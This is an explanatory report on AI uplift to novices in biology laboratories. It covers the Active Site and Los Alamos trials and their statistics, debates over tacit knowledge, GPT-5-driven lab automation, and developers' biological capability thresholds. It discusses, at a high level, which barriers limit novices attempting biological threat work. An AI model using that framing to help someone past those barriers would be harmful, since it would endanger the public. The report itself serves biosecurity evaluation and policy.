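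The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because the people whose scores rise most may not be the first to succeed. Suppose a plan needs 80 points out of 100 to work. If a model raises a novice from 10 points to 50 and a trained biologist from 65 to 82, the novice has improved more, but only the biologist now has a working plan. A specialist who already scored 85 gains a few points and saves some time. In this example, the model makes the most difference to what people can achieve when they start just below 80 points, as a biologist working outside her own field might.

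That group is close to the one in Anthropic's virology trial, whose members had doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They gained 27 points, but every protocol they produced still had at least one critical failure, so even this group did not reach the bar on that task. Zhang's novices outscored experts on some question sets, which seems to contradict the predicted order. But their tasks were separate questions, so a mistake on one did not affect the next. Expertise probably matters more when a person has to notice a mistake in one step before building on it.

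To test this directly, researchers would need to give novices and trained biologists the same long task and the same model, with an internet-only group for each. OpenAI's 2024 trial had those four groups, but its biologists used a less restricted version of GPT-4 than its students did.

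## How much does AI help novices in a laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with AI were no more likely to finish a demanding sequence of tasks than novices with the internet alone, but they got slightly further on most of the individual tasks. A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory also provides weak evidence of a modest benefit. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced with far stronger ones.

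### Eight weeks without a teacher

Hong and colleagues ran the large trial for Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They recruited 153 people, about four-fifths of them undergraduates. Participants averaged about 5 out of 30 on a survey of laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They earned an hourly wage, and a bonus if they finished.

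The trial had five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants used low-risk materials and did each task separately, so nobody carried out a complete project. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), B and C. The other two were a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final measurement task.

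Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn how the equipment worked and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but they had to grow cells successfully before starting task C. They were not allowed to study for the tasks at home.

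The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At the start, these included o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. The group got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so the filters can't explain a weak result. Everyone, including the internet-only group, had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

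The scientists who judged the samples did not know who had used AI. Two staff members collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial, and their detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. After the trial, but still without knowing the groups, they lowered the passing mark for task C to match what their own staff could achieve. The lower mark raised the success rate on that task, but it applied equally to both groups.

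### Who finished the core tasks?

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well about 76% of the time by chance. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the internet-only rate or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

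This result surprised most of the experts and forecasters whose predictions Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. However, so few participants finished that different outcomes for one or two people could have reversed the order of the groups. Active Site also published success rates for each task, and the AI group had the higher rate on four of the five.

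| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Core task C | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| Final measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

More people completed task C with AI than with the internet alone (14 compared with 9), but fewer of them completed all the core tasks (4 compared with 5). If success at task B had been unrelated to success at task C, only about two people in each group would have finished both. So the same few people tended to succeed at several difficult tasks, as in the five-step example where half the people were much stronger than the rest.

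The results for task B also contradicted the researchers' expectations. When they planned the trial, they used pilot simulations in which AI raised success on task B from 58.5% to 85.5%, the largest gain on any core task. In the trial, fewer than one in five people in either group completed the task, and AI users did slightly worse.

### Cell culture

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 with the internet alone. The P value of 0.059 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether AI helped. A two-sided test, which also checks whether AI did harm, would give about 0.1. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing several tasks, reasoning that each task involves a separate skill.

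A second analysis included only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of internet users succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). But people who stay to the end of a trial may differ from those who leave, so excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The analysis of all 153 people is therefore more reliable.

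People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average (95% confidence interval 1 to 11 days). This average counts everyone who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days, so it partly reflects the larger number of successes in the AI group. The medians are easier to interpret. Half of the AI group had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. The AI group also typically needed three attempts, and the internet-only group four.

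More than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves cell culture, even though it is a standard example of work that depends on tacit knowledge. Because so many succeeded without AI, the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if every AI user had succeeded.

Differences between people mattered about as much as access to AI. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of reasoning with visual patterns was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture, compared with 1.8 times for having access to AI. Among AI users, those who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed. These comparisons are exploratory, though, and only 127 people took the reasoning test, which was given at the end of the trial.

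AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images. Even so, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Progress along the way

Most participants failed the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far people got. They divided the tasks other than the warm-up into 22 steps, from starting work to final success. For every step except the last one in task B, the share of participants who reached it was larger in the AI group.

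The AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps depend on one another. Nobody can reach the fifth step of a task without passing the first four, so a group in which more people start a task will probably lead on many of the later steps too. Hong and colleagues accounted for this by statistically modelling the furthest step each person reached. They estimated a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. That is fairly good evidence of some benefit, but it does not show how large the benefit was.

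The researchers also chose one milestone per task before the trial, so they could not have picked these measures to suit the results. On the final measurement task, 18% of AI users reached the milestone, compared with 9% of internet users. The AI group also did better on cell culture (75% to 65%) and task B (29% to 24%), and 13% of each group reached the milestone on task C. None of these differences was statistically significant.

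### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in one model. The model estimates the probability *p* that person *i* succeeds at task *j*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*ⱼ + *u*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*x*ᵢ

Here *a*ⱼ is how easy task *j* is, *u*ᵢ is how skilled person *i* is, and *b*ⱼ is how much AI helps with task *j*. The variable *x*ᵢ is 1 if person *i* had AI and 0 if not. The model includes *u*ᵢ because a skilled person may pass several tasks, and those successes shouldn't count as independent evidence about AI.

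The model also assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks are related. When a task has little data, the model moves the estimate for that task towards the average of the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. For example, only 13 people completed the final measurement task, so its risk ratio of 1.58 is weak evidence by itself, and the model gives more weight to the results from the other tasks.

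For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the full core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1 even though fewer AI users finished the sequence, because the model also uses their better results on other tasks.

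This analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers chose it after seeing the results. They had planned separate tests, but so few people finished that those tests could reveal little. They compared four models and chose the one that best predicted results left out when fitting it. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, though they differed on individual tasks.

The usual risk of choosing an analysis late seems modest here because the interval includes the possibility that AI has no effect. The estimate of 1.4 is still a hypothesis for the next trial to test. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the trial, describes the 1.4 as progress through the steps, but it refers to success at a whole task.

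Hong and colleagues say the upper limit probably rules out an average gain of more than 2.6 times per task for novices using mid-2025 models on tasks like these. Gains can compound over a longer project. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9.

### What could the trial have missed?

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose that 5% of people succeed with the internet alone and 20% succeed with AI. For a standard two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

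*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₀ = 0.05 and *p*₁ = 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2075 / 0.0225, or about 72 people per group. A slightly fuller version gives 75, almost exactly the size of the groups in the trial. Detecting smaller gains requires far more people, as the table shows.

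| True success rate with AI, if 5% succeed without it | Chance that a trial with 75 per group detects the gain | People needed per group for an 80% chance | Chance of four or fewer finishers among 77 AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | about 435 | 11% |
| 15% | 53% | about 140 | 0.7% |
| 20% | 80% | about 75 | 0.02% |

A trial of this size would miss a doubling from 5% to 10% about four times in five. If AI had doubled the success rate to 10%, a result as low as the actual four finishers would still happen about one time in nine (last column). If AI had raised the rate to 20%, a result that low would happen about once in 4,000 trials. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large gain from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a doubling.

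The trial was less sensitive than the researchers had planned because the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. They had expected 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test. After the trial, they estimated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Tripling the odds would raise the success rate from the internet-only group's actual 6.6% to about 17%.

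The setting also limits how far the result applies outside the study. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, which made the work easier than a real project. But the novices had only eight weeks and could not study in their own time, while a determined person might spend much longer. *From Protocol to Pipette* points to another untested case, in which a novice plans the work with AI and trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out.

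### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025) describes a much smaller study by Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a common three-day procedure. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024.

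On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had completed all three days. Laboratory analysis confirmed that three people with o1 and two without it had made the intended product.

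Experts gave hints to anyone in either group who got stuck, which probably helped the internet-only group catch up. The results of the second attempt are therefore a poor measure of what people can do alone. The Los Alamos researchers say the study was too small for statistical significance, and that its results are only "consistent with" AI improving people's skills.

The pilot is more useful for its observations of how people worked. In early sessions, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Some volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and went back to text. Switching to o1 seemed to stop this mistake, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a writer with wet-lab training, argues that a confident mistake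 does more damage in a laboratory than on a written test, because it can waste hours of work and lead a novice to improvise unsafely.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that their procedure was too easy. They think almost nobody should be able to complete a good test without AI, because otherwise there is little room to show a benefit. By that standard, Active Site's core tasks were well chosen, since only 6.6% of the internet-only group finished them. But nearly everyone with AI failed them too, so there were few successes to compare. The Los Alamos team suggests dividing a task into parts, so that people who fail one part can still attempt the next.

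Hong and colleagues mention other hands-on studies by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but describe such work as rare and either small or short. Their own trial therefore remains the main evidence on how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

### Why the evidence arrives late

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an account of the Active Site trial by one of the researchers who ran it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The researcher estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Unlike those tests, a laboratory trial needs new participants each time it is run.

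Four frontier models came out during the trial, but Hong and colleagues list only two that participants received. They published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, o3 was ten months old, and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored higher than it on the VCT. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, so they can't wait for a trial like this one.

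METR's account suggests running a laboratory trial about every six months, with several models in each, to check whether the quicker written tests are accurate. Between trials, developers would still use written tests for each release. This could work for a model that a developer runs on its own servers, because the developer can add safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but it would not work for an open-weight model such as Beam, because the developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

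According to the same account, finding people who can run such a trial may be a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place. Detecting smaller effects would still be expensive. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 870 people. At the same cost per person, that would come to almost $11 million, though spreading the fixed costs over more participants should lower the figure.

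The Los Alamos researchers propose a cheaper compromise. They would run one or more large trials to find out exactly where and how AI helps people, then turn those cases into text, audio or video tests for later models. These tests would be quick to repeat and based on problems that real novices had met. Researchers would still need to check them against new trials, because people's skill at using AI changes along with the models.

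Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial, but a search found no published repeat with 2026 models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) still describes trials with newer models as future work, though its reanalysis of the 2025 conversations suggests that such trials could find a larger benefit.

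## Why did high test scores not carry over to the laboratory, and will the gap last?

In mid-2025, the best general-purpose models outscored most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but novices who used them in the laboratory finished the core tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Wrong advice caused some of that gap, and 2026 models no longer make several of the worst mistakes. The part caused by novices' lack of bench practice will probably last longer, though researchers disagree about how large it is.

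There are four main explanations. More than one can be true, but each predicts something different about stronger models.

| Main reason for the gap | What a stronger model should change |
|---|---|
| Hands-on skill is the limit | Little, until robots or better demonstrations replace practice |
| The models gave wrong advice | A lot, even if users learn nothing new about AI |
| People used the models badly | Little, unless the model copes with vague questions; training users should help even with an old model |
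| The trial was too short | Little by itself; more time should raise success in both groups |

### Wrong advice

The conversation logs from the 2025 trial show that the models were more useful for some tasks than for others. According to Hong and colleagues, participants got good step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Core task B was harder for the models because participants first had to analyse data and choose the right materials from a supplied set. The models often chose the wrong ones. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner than internet users, but were correct about as often. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

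Rodriguez and colleagues, a team from SecureBio and RAND, later reviewed the AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks for task B. They focused on the choice of materials and method because it was essential to success and fairly easy to check in the notebooks. It also needs only a computer, so they expected a model with enough context to get it right.

In the trial's original data, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. Only 12 succeeded, and some of the other 44 may have failed because they used the wrong materials rather than because of their bench work. The reanalysis instead counted what each person used in their last attempt.

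| Stage of task B | AI users | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the trial | 77 | |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right selection | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

On this count, 31 of the people who failed had the wrong selection or method, and only 17 had both right. The success rate at the hands-on step may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original data implied.

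This weakens the hands-on explanation, because more people went wrong in a choice they could make at a computer than in the work that followed. It doesn't refute that explanation, because more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed. The 41% success rate is also based on only 29 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, in which case the others would have done worse at the bench even with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how the others would have done.

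A rough calculation suggests that this uncertainty affects whether the AI group's advantage would have been statistically significant. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 would have completed the task. That is 32% of the AI group, compared with 18% of the internet-only group, a significant difference by the trial's own test. But if the 31 who actually chose wrongly had been only half as successful at the bench as the others, about 18 people would have finished, or 24% of the group, which the trial could not have distinguished from chance.

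The counts cover only AI users, so we can't tell from them whether bad advice led people to choose worse than they would have alone. The internet-only group found task B about as hard. But the task needs no laboratory skill, so a reliable model should have given its users a clear advantage, and these models did not.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the mid-2025 models made, and give good advice much more reliably when the prompt is poor. This is the best evidence so far that part of the gap is closing. But it comes from the kind of step on which stronger models were most likely to improve, and is weaker evidence about advice on work that a person has to judge by eye or feel. SecureBio also wrote the virology test whose scores did not carry over to the laboratory, so it has some stake in the answer. A new trial would be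 more convincing than better answers to old questions, because a person can still misread good advice or carry it out badly.

### How people used the models

Some participants barely used the models over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, or roughly a million words. About 40% never uploaded an image. The trial researcher who wrote METR's account suspects that many people are slow to learn how to get the most from AI, but thinks more data is needed to know whether images would have helped.

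Uploading photographs to AI may not have helped much in 2025. Hong and colleagues' trial found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52). Everyday laboratory photographs are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which announced BioBasicsBench, points out that earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of ordinary results. GPT-6 Astra's large improvement on BioBasicsBench suggests that uploading a photograph is more useful now than it was during the trial.

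Heavy users of the models were not clearly more successful either. Hong and colleagues think this argues against a simple rule that more AI use brings better results, and suggest that using the models well takes more skill than people gained in four hours of training. The data are too imprecise to settle the matter, because the odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit. People who are stuck also tend to ask more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

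Both groups rated YouTube above any single model. The comparison was slightly unfair to AI, because participants divided their attention among models from three companies, but the result makes sense for laboratory work. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what healthy cells look like, which text conveys poorly. Everyone in the trial could watch the same free videos, so to improve participants' manual technique, the models had to add to what the videos already taught.

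The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so AI users probably didn't lose faith in the models because the work was hard. Hong and colleagues therefore attribute the loss of faith to the models themselves. This is consistent with the explanation that the models gave wrong advice, since people who have wasted days on a bad suggestion would trust the next one less. But people who asked poor questions and got poor answers would have lost faith too.

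In medicine, people using capable models have done much worse than the models alone. According to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3% of cases, and their users in fewer than 44.2%. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. The task consisted of talking to a chatbot, so a lack of manual skill can't explain the gap of 60 percentage points in identifying conditions. Beginners in the computer-based biology trials also often scored below the models they were using.

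Biology tests probably hide this problem because experts write the questions. Hong and colleagues note that such questions use technical terms and include the relevant details, while a novice may not know the terms, which details to give, or what to ask next. In this account, a test score measures what a model can do for someone who already understands the problem.

If newer models cope better with poor questions, however, written tests could understate how fast uplift is growing. Suppose an older model gives the right advice on 90% of well-written questions and 40% of vague ones, while a newer model does so on 95% and 85%. Scores on a test with well-written questions from experts would rise by five points. But if three quarters of a novice's questions are vague, she would get the right advice 87.5% of the time instead of 52.5%, a gain of 35 points. These numbers are invented, but the direction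 matches what Rodriguez and colleagues report about poor prompts.

Good questions still matter with the newest models, as Astra's response to one-sentence hints showed in the test by Reilly and colleagues. Their original brief deliberately did not point to the important evidence, and a novice's questions often wouldn't either, because she doesn't know which record matters.

### Would more time have helped?

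Active Site attributes the low success rates in both groups partly to the short timeframe, along with the difficulty of the tasks and the participants' inexperience. The 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. The organisers released the tasks at different times, and nobody could start core task C before succeeding at cell culture.

Under that rule, the AI group typically started task C two weeks sooner because its members succeeded at cell culture earlier. This left them about three weeks for task C, while the typical internet user had about one. The extra time could account for some of the AI group's better result on that task, and the internet-only group might have caught up in a longer trial.

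More time could also have had the opposite effect. So few people finished the core sequence that a difference between the groups had little chance to appear, and a six-month trial might have produced enough successes to show one. The short timeframe therefore explains the low success rates well, but the small difference between the groups poorly. Finishing two weeks sooner helps someone with a deadline, but it may not change what a patient person without one eventually achieves.

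### How hard is tacit knowledge to learn?

Much of the disagreement about hands-on skill comes from calling very different abilities "tacit knowledge". *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others, October 2026) argues that laboratory inexperience is a poor basis for security. The seven, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, rank skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

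| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

These times are the scientists' own estimates. Jia and colleagues complain that people treat the whole list as a single barrier, when only the skills towards the end take years and need access to experts. They think beginners can learn the others within weeks, because training material is easy to find and many protocols tolerate a fair number of mistakes. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022, and iGEM, a yearly contest in engineering biological systems that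 attracts 7,500 students, some still at high school.

Those figures show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them learn it from teachers. The 2025 trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the internet-only group taught themselves cell culture within eight weeks, which agrees with the first rows of the table.

The same trial also supports the sceptics. All of its tasks were standard procedures, and the organisers had simplified some of them, yet fewer than 7% of either group completed the three core tasks. A person might learn each skill in a few weeks and still need much longer to do them all well in one project. The reanalysis complicates this explanation, since many people failed task B because of a wrong choice rather than poor technique.

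Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the most detailed sceptical case, citing state weapons programmes whose professional staff still needed years of help from experienced colleagues. Jia and colleagues reply that the literature on tacit knowledge is often really about expert judgement, the last row of their table. Both sides could be right about the skills they describe, but they disagree about whether a harmful project needs expert judgement at all. The SecureBio group thinks the simplest projects require only basic skills, while Hindustan Times says it is essential to know what went wrong in a delicate experiment and how to fix the next one. The newspaper adds that a textbook alone can't teach this, but that AI models are helping.

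In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, published in April 2025, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio said that a lack of the right expertise was "one of the major reasons" earlier attempts to make biological weapons failed. Whether AI can supply that expertise depends largely on whether an expert could have put it into words. Jia and colleagues, like Sandbrink, separate "weak" tacit knowledge, which people could write down, from "somatic" knowledge, or physical skill. Donoughe told TIME that the virology test was meant to cover the kind of information that experienced colleagues pass on in person. High scores on it suggest that models already have a good deal of weak tacit knowledge. We can learn almost nothing from them about the somatic kind, which a model can describe but a user still has to practise.

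Neither side has direct evidence about a complete harmful project. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is only "one small step" on a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers, and that the risk is very hard to test from end to end. Even if SecureBio is right about basic skills, a novice who learned them would still face obstacles that no laboratory trial has included.

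### Can robots do the hands-on part?

Automation could help people who never learn the manual skills. Two harmless projects with GPT-5, released in August 2025, show how much of the work still needed people in early 2026. Professional scientists ran both projects, so they are better evidence of what AI adds for trained biologists than of what it adds for novices.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the first, a collaboration with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 tried to improve a common two-stage procedure for joining pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria. For the joining stage, it proposed eight to ten new versions per round. Scientists tested them and uploaded the measurements, and the best results went into the next prompt. The prompts followed a fixed pattern, and people gave GPT-5 no guidance beyond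 answering clarifying questions. Together, the best versions of the two stages produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of starting DNA.

Most of the gain came from the simpler of GPT-5's two ideas. GPT-5 took five rounds and 44 versions to find a new way of joining the DNA, which improved the result 2.6-fold. For the copying stage, a small change in how the scientists handled the cells, found in one round of 13 versions, improved the result 36-fold. Laboratories generally avoid that kind of handling because they consider the cells fragile, but the cells tolerated it well. Unwritten lab rules can be wrong or overcautious, so not knowing them isn't always a disadvantage.

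No team of biologists tried to improve the same procedure without GPT-5, so the 79-fold figure does not measure uplift. Several promising versions did worse when the scientists retested them, and the final figure comes from three repeats. OpenAI does not expect the new joining method to compete with the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, built a robot that could carry out the procedure from instructions in plain English. A language model translated the instructions into movements, a camera system located the equipment, and planning software calculated how to move safely. One of GPT-5's early versions of the procedure beat the standard one 2.39-fold when people did the work and 2.13-fold when the robot did. The robot's results could therefore be used to compare procedures almost as well as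 people's could. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI thinks more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and a closer imitation of how people handle cells would help.

That tenfold loss is a rare measurement of how much practical skill contributed to one procedure. The loss matters a lot to someone who needs the product, but hardly at all to a researcher who wants to know which recipe is best, because it is about the same for both recipes.

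The second project used a much larger automated laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to the Boston laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to make a standard test protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the machinery of cells but no living cells. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. The cost fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous published record of $698, and the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

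Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had made a mistake converting units, so the mixtures lacked most of their ingredients and made no protein. This error rate covers only designs that had passed an automatic check, which a novice working alone with a chatbot does not have. The check rejected any design that broke the rules for volumes, layout or available materials, and Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed because some would fail.

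Besides loading the machines, people chose the scientific problem, set the limits within which GPT-5 could work, and wrote every protocol that the robots followed. Early measurements of identical mixtures varied by more than 40%, so staff changed several stock solutions and tested them by hand, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and they improved the DNA and cell extract that went into every mixture. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests in small tubes. Staff ran tests in this format by hand when they retested the best mixtures from the fourth round.

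It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, points out that the largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team made several changes at once. GPT-5 got internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat, and the robots got better DNA and cell extract. Michael Jewett, whose team held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. GPT-5 did suggest one of the key substitutions in Jewett's recipe before it saw his paper. But the robots tested about 24 times as many mixtures as Jewett's team had, and a less capable program with that many attempts might have found savings too.

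The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 more, a standard test detected six of them and another test detected nine. The improvement still has commercial value, as *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ginkgo already sells the new mixture. OpenAI acknowledges in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that practical laboratory work still needs experienced operators.

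In both projects, automation moved the hands-on work from the person with the question to professional staff and their machines. A biologist who can pay for such a laboratory may need far less bench skill. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service in which customers describe an experiment in ordinary language and get a price for having the robots run it. In the five-step model, this service raises the chance of success at the step that AI advice could not improve, but only for procedures that the company's robots can already do.

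Most laboratories have not reached that stage. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, also reported by R&D World, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork, 13% in automating workflows and experiments, and 1% in the wet lab. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents probably named only the main area, and some of the others may also have found AI useful at the bench.

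Smith and colleagues expect automated laboratories to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years. Most of them work for a company that sells such laboratories. Their project also left an important part of the prediction untested, because they kept GPT-5 focused on designing the mixtures and chose not to let it write the robots' protocols. If models learn to write and correct those protocols, robots could take on new procedures without an expert preparing each one. Until then, specialists will have to automate each new procedure before people without bench skills can use it.

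## What size of edge counts as substantive, and what have developers concluded?

When AI's edge becomes substantive depends on how large an edge one requires. In July 2025, OpenAI began to treat a model as able to help novices create known biological threats, though it did not claim to have shown that the model could. In September 2026, Anthropic still thought that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the world's leading specialists in developing new biological threats. A laboratory trial could test an intermediate threshold, such as a gain of ten percentage points in novices' success rate, but no published trial has found a gain that large.

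### The levels developers use

Several developers have promised stricter safeguards for models that reach a set level of ability. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company calls these "if-then" commitments: if a model passes the level, then the safeguards must follow. The table puts the levels for biology into plain words. (CBRN levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons.)

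| Level | Whom the model could help | What it could help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (former) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain such weapons, and use them |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (present) | The same people | The same, for chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
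| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | People with few resources | Cause mass casualties |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Develop highly dangerous new threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (present) | Teams that lack world-leading specialists | Develop new weapons from start to finish |

High, CBRN-3 and CB-1 are close to one another. Google DeepMind's level instead concerns people with little money and equipment, whether or not they have training. To reach CB-1, a model must be able to "significantly help" people, according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's policy. OpenAI requires "meaningful" help. Neither word comes with a number, so two careful evaluators could disagree about whether the same trial shows that a model has reached the level.

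OpenAI also measures help against the tools available in 2021, so its High threshold is easier to reach than one measured against today's free chatbots and AI search.

Anthropic has reworded its higher level, CB-2, more than once. In March 2025, it added a level to its September 2023 policy (Anthropic, 2023) for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. CB-2 later referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Since 26 May 2026, a model has met the threshold only if it can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic described the change as a clarification.

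On a plain reading, the new bar is higher, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best specialist. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic would have found it harder to defend both conclusions together under the earlier wording.

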